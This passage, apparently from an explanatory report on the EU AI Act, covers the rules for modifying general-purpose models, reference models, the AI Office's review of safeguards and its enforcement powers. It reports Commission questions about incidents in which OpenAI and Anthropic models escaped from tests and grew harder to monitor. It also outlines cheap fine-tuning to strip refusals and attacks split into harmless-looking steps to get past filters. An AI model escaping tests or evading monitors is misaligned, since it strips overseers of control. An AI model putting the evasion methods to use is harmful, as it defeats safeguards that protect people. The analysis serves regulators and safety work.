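If Birch crosses the threshold, the Commission presumes that Birch's version has high-impact capabilities, because the original had them. Birch must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross the threshold, which can be before the training starts. It must then meet the systemic-risk duties for its version, including evaluation, mitigation, incident reporting and security. Alder remains the provider of the original.

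Birch's technical documentation and summary of training data need to cover only the modification, but the Commission grants no similar reduction for systemic risk. This makes sense, because a risk can come from the combination of old and new training. For example, Alder-1 might be able to describe how hospital networks work but not attack them, and training on Birch's data might add that ability.

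If Birch trains the model through Alder's interface and never holds the weights, Alder may count as the one that modified it. The Commission decides this case by case and says control over the weights may be an important factor.

#### Whether computing power is the right test

The Commission chose a relative test because training on the same data takes more computing power with a larger model. Under a fixed limit, someone who modified a large model could therefore have become a provider when someone who did the same work on a small model did not. The Commission also expects that the original provider could not foresee how such a large modification would change the risk, which is a good reason to move the duty to the modifier.

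The test gives odd results for the largest models, though. If Alder's next model takes 3×10²⁶ operations to train, the line rises to 10²⁶. Birch could then use 5×10²⁵ operations to modify that model and stay below the line. If Birch used the same amount to train its own model from scratch, it would reach five times the Act's threshold for systemic risk.

A more serious weakness is that removing safeguards takes very little computing power. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word). If Alder-1 has 500 billion parameters and Birch trains it on 10 million tokens of examples of it obeying harmful requests, Birch uses about 3×10¹⁹ operations. That is less than one 300,000th of the 10²⁵ line, yet it might undo most of the refusal training.

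The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that Birch had significantly changed the model's systemic risk and was therefore its provider. Birch would reply that it had relied on the Commission's own number. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

Until it rules, a developer can't safely assume that a small modification is the modifier's responsibility. The Commission's reasoning suggests that the original developer keeps the duty unless it could not have foreseen the change. Anybody who follows AI research can foresee that some customers will train the model to stop refusing requests. The Commission wrote in 2025 that few modifications might meet the threshold then, so in most chains the original developer is probably still the only company with systemic-risk duties.

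### Leaning on an earlier assessment

A signatory can reuse parts of a model's own earlier assessment, and can sometimes also rely on the assessment of a different model. Under the Code's rule on "similarly safe or safer" models, the signatory compares the new model with an earlier one, called the safe reference model. Samwald and colleagues apply the rule to each risk separately, so a model could count as similarly safe or safer for manipulation risk but not for cyber offence risk.

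The reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code came out, or it has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
- The signatory has "sufficient visibility" into its characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- Nothing else gives reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

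The new model must then pass three comparisons with the reference model. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen. The new model must not score higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The signatory must also not know of any difference in design or safeguards that it could expect to increase the risk materially.

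Suppose Alder builds a smaller and cheaper model, Alder-1 Mini, and runs three short hacking benchmarks that meet the Code's standard for such tests. Alder-1 scored 41, 58 and 22 on them, and Mini scores 39, 58 and 20. Mini passes this part because it scores no higher than Alder-1 on any benchmark. If Mini had scored 27 on the last one, Alder would have had to show that the increase was minor and did not materially raise the risk, even though Mini scored lower on the first.

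However, Mini would fail even with lower benchmark scores if Alder planned to release Mini's weights while keeping those of Alder-1 secret. A criminal could then run Mini without its filter, which would be a new way for the harm to happen.

A model that qualifies is exempt from outside evaluation for that risk, before and after release. If it qualifies for every risk, Alder can also skip the six-monthly updates of its Model Report. Alder still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

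The rule saves a lot of duplicate work, but small increases can add up. If Alder compared each new model only with the one before it and treated a one-point rise as negligible each time, the score could rise six points over six models. Alder could avoid this by comparing each new model with the one that outsiders last tested.

If a reference model loses its status, for instance because it turns out to be more dangerous than its provider thought, the signatory has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. The new model can stay on the market under the exemption during that time, which seems generous if the reference model lost its status because of a serious flaw that both models share.

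#### Why another company's closed model makes a poor reference

Suppose Birch has crossed the one-third line and signed the Code, and wants to use Alder-1 as its reference and avoid paying for outside evaluators. The Code assumes that a signatory has sufficient visibility into its own models. It assumes the same for another company's model only if the signatory has all the information needed to assess that model fully, including the weights.

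If Birch modified Alder-1 through an interface, it never had the weights. Even if it has a copy of them, it probably doesn't have Alder's internal test results, details of the training data, or the version without refusals. Birch can run benchmarks on the public product, but Alder's filter may block some questions and lower the score. Birch would then be comparing its own model with Alder's model and filter combined.

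Birch may not even be able to confirm that Alder-1 qualifies as a reference, because Model Reports go to the AI Office and providers publish at most a summary. Alder might also know of a serious incident that would disqualify the model and have no reason to tell Birch.

The Code lets signatories allow for missing information with a wider safety margin, so it does not completely rule out using another company's closed model. But Birch would have to set that margin without knowing what was missing. Birch would also struggle with the benchmarks, because a company that uses 1.2×10²⁵ operations on a model normally wants it to score higher.

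Alder could solve most of this by giving Birch its full assessment under a confidentiality agreement. Alder may not want to, because the assessment would show a possible competitor much of what Alder knows about building the model. An openly downloadable model is easier to use as a reference because anyone can test the weights, but Birch would still need information about how the developer trained it.

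### How the AI Office decides whether a measure is adequate

The Code usually requires measures to be "appropriate" or "state of the art" rather than prescribing a particular tool or score, so the AI Office has to decide whether each measure meets that standard. Best practice is what providers of models with systemic risk accept at the time as the best way to assess and reduce that risk. The state of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. An appropriate measure can be at either level, or more innovative still, as long as it is suitable and necessary for its purpose.

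In practice, Samwald and colleagues expect that appropriate measures will in many cases have to be at least state of the art, except where a provider can conclusively rule out a risk by simpler means. If Alder tells the AI Office that three competitors use the same filter, that suggests at most that the filter is best practice, which does not show it is good enough for a model that can break into hospital networks.

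The Code also requires safeguards to be appropriate, but Appendix 3.3 requires the techniques for testing them to be at least state of the art. Alder could therefore use a cheap, simple filter if it had tested the filter very well, but an advanced filter that it had tested poorly would not meet the standard.

This seems the right approach, because a regulator can rarely tell from a description whether a safeguard works. The Code also encourages cheaper methods that are at least as safe, which should reassure companies that buy tools from third parties.

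A provider cannot use its safeguards to avoid the rules altogether. If Alder argued that Alder-1 has no systemic risk because the filter is so effective, the European Commission would reject the argument, because it considers the filter one way to reduce a risk that the model still poses.

#### What the Model Report shows

The AI Office's main evidence is the Model Report. Its least technical parts are probably the most useful for judging mitigation along a value chain. Alder has to explain its assumptions about how others will use the model and build it into their systems, and how uncertain those assumptions are. It must also list the versions it offers, explain how their safeguards differ, and compare the risk with safeguards to the risk when testers bring out the model's full ability. If the AI Office doubts a test, it can ask for many random transcripts beyond the five included in every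 report.

Alder must send the report by the time it places the model on the market. If the AI Office considers Alder to be acting in good faith, Alder may send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The Code does not require providers to wait for approval, so customers may be using the model while the AI Office is still reading the report.

For companies that have not signed the Code, the Commission suggests a "gap analysis" comparing what the company does with what the Code requires. It warns them to expect more questions and more requests for access to their models. Signatories can expect the Commission to focus on whether they follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine for commitments they have carried out.

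### From questions to fines

The Commission describes its approach as collaborative, staged and proportionate, and it encourages providers to talk to the AI Office while they are still training a model. If Alder's report left doubts about its filter, an informal conversation would probably come first. The Commission could then use its formal powers:

- **Requests for information.** Under Article 91, it could demand Alder's test records and its contract with the filter's seller.
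- **Evaluations.** If the answers were insufficient, or if it wanted to investigate a systemic risk, it could test the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through an interface or to the source code.
- **Corrective measures.** Under Article 93, it could require Alder to add mitigations if an evaluation had raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It could also have Alder restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Alder could offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding.
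- **Fines.** Under Article 101, it could fine Alder for refusing access to the model or ignoring a corrective measure, as well as for breaching its main duties. The maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission does not have to go through every step. It could fine a company for giving misleading answers without evaluating the company's model. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so until then the Commission can't treat those models like newer ones.

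#### The requests of August and November 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained these powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, writes that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The requests showed that the AI Office now expected providers to have finished their preparations, such as drafting documentation and either signing the Code or complying in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55.

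According to ECO, Virkkunen said the requests covered how companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor the models after release. The companies replied, and in November the AI Office was still analysing the answers. In a value chain, an outside expert may test only the developer's own version of a model, so monitoring after release is often the developer's best chance of discovering what a company like Birch or Cedar has done.

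*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in early November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had escaped from tests. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

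Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the reports did not give the Commission an overall view. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If a developer can miss what its model does in its own tests, it will find it even harder to track a modified version inside another company's product.

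Virkkunen called requests for information the usual first step and said that investigations were also possible. On 24 November Uuk still described the Commission as gathering information. He also reports an open letter in which three research and advocacy groups and several supporters urged EU leaders to ensure that the Commission uses all its powers, including evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

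The letter also asks the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about, for example, test results and computing power, because the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations. This criticism is fair, since the AI Office can tell from a Model Report whether an argument is weak, but needs its own testers, or outside ones it can trust, to check whether the evidence is true.

### Two files on the same filter

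Suppose Alder and another fictional provider, Rowan, both buy the filter that blocked 99% of dangerous single messages in its maker's test. Each company sells a model that works alone for hours and that customers can modify. They also use the same 30% line and 12-point safety margin for break-ins to the mock hospital network.

Rowan's model breaks in 40% of the time without the filter. Rowan reasons that a filter which blocks 99% of dangerous messages will leave 1% of the attacks, so it multiplies 40% by 0.01 and reports a success rate of 0.4%. With the margin, the rate is 12.4%, far below the line. Rowan attaches the seller's test report, notes that other leading developers use the filter, and writes that customers should keep the filter on.

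With neither refusals nor filter, Alder's model breaks in 22% of the time, or 34% with the margin. Alder then has its testers attack the complete system over whole sessions, including attacks split into hundreds of harmless-looking steps. The success rate is 3%. Because a customer like Birch might train away the refusals, Alder also tests the model with only the filter. The rate rises to 14%, or 26% with the margin, still under the line.

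Alder concludes that it can accept losing the refusals but not the filter. It has the host run the filter where neither Birch nor Cedar can switch it off, and the model stops answering if the filter fails. The host must tell Alder about any fault within a day. In its Model Report, Alder lists the kinds of attack that succeeded most often, names the loss of the filter as a condition that would undermine its justification, and promises to repeat the tests whenever the seller updates the product.

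The AI Office should accept Alder's file and reject Rowan's, although Rowan reports the lower risk. Rowan's 0.4% figure is untested, because the seller tested single messages and not whole attacks. The real figure could be close to 40%. Rowan's case also depends on customers keeping the filter on, but Rowan cannot make them do so or find out if they don't.

Alder's file is adequate because it links the filter to the harm, describes tests of the filter with the model customers will use, and covers what happens when another company changes something. Rowan could do the same without replacing the filter. It might then find that it needs a stronger filter, because its model is better at attacks than Alder's.
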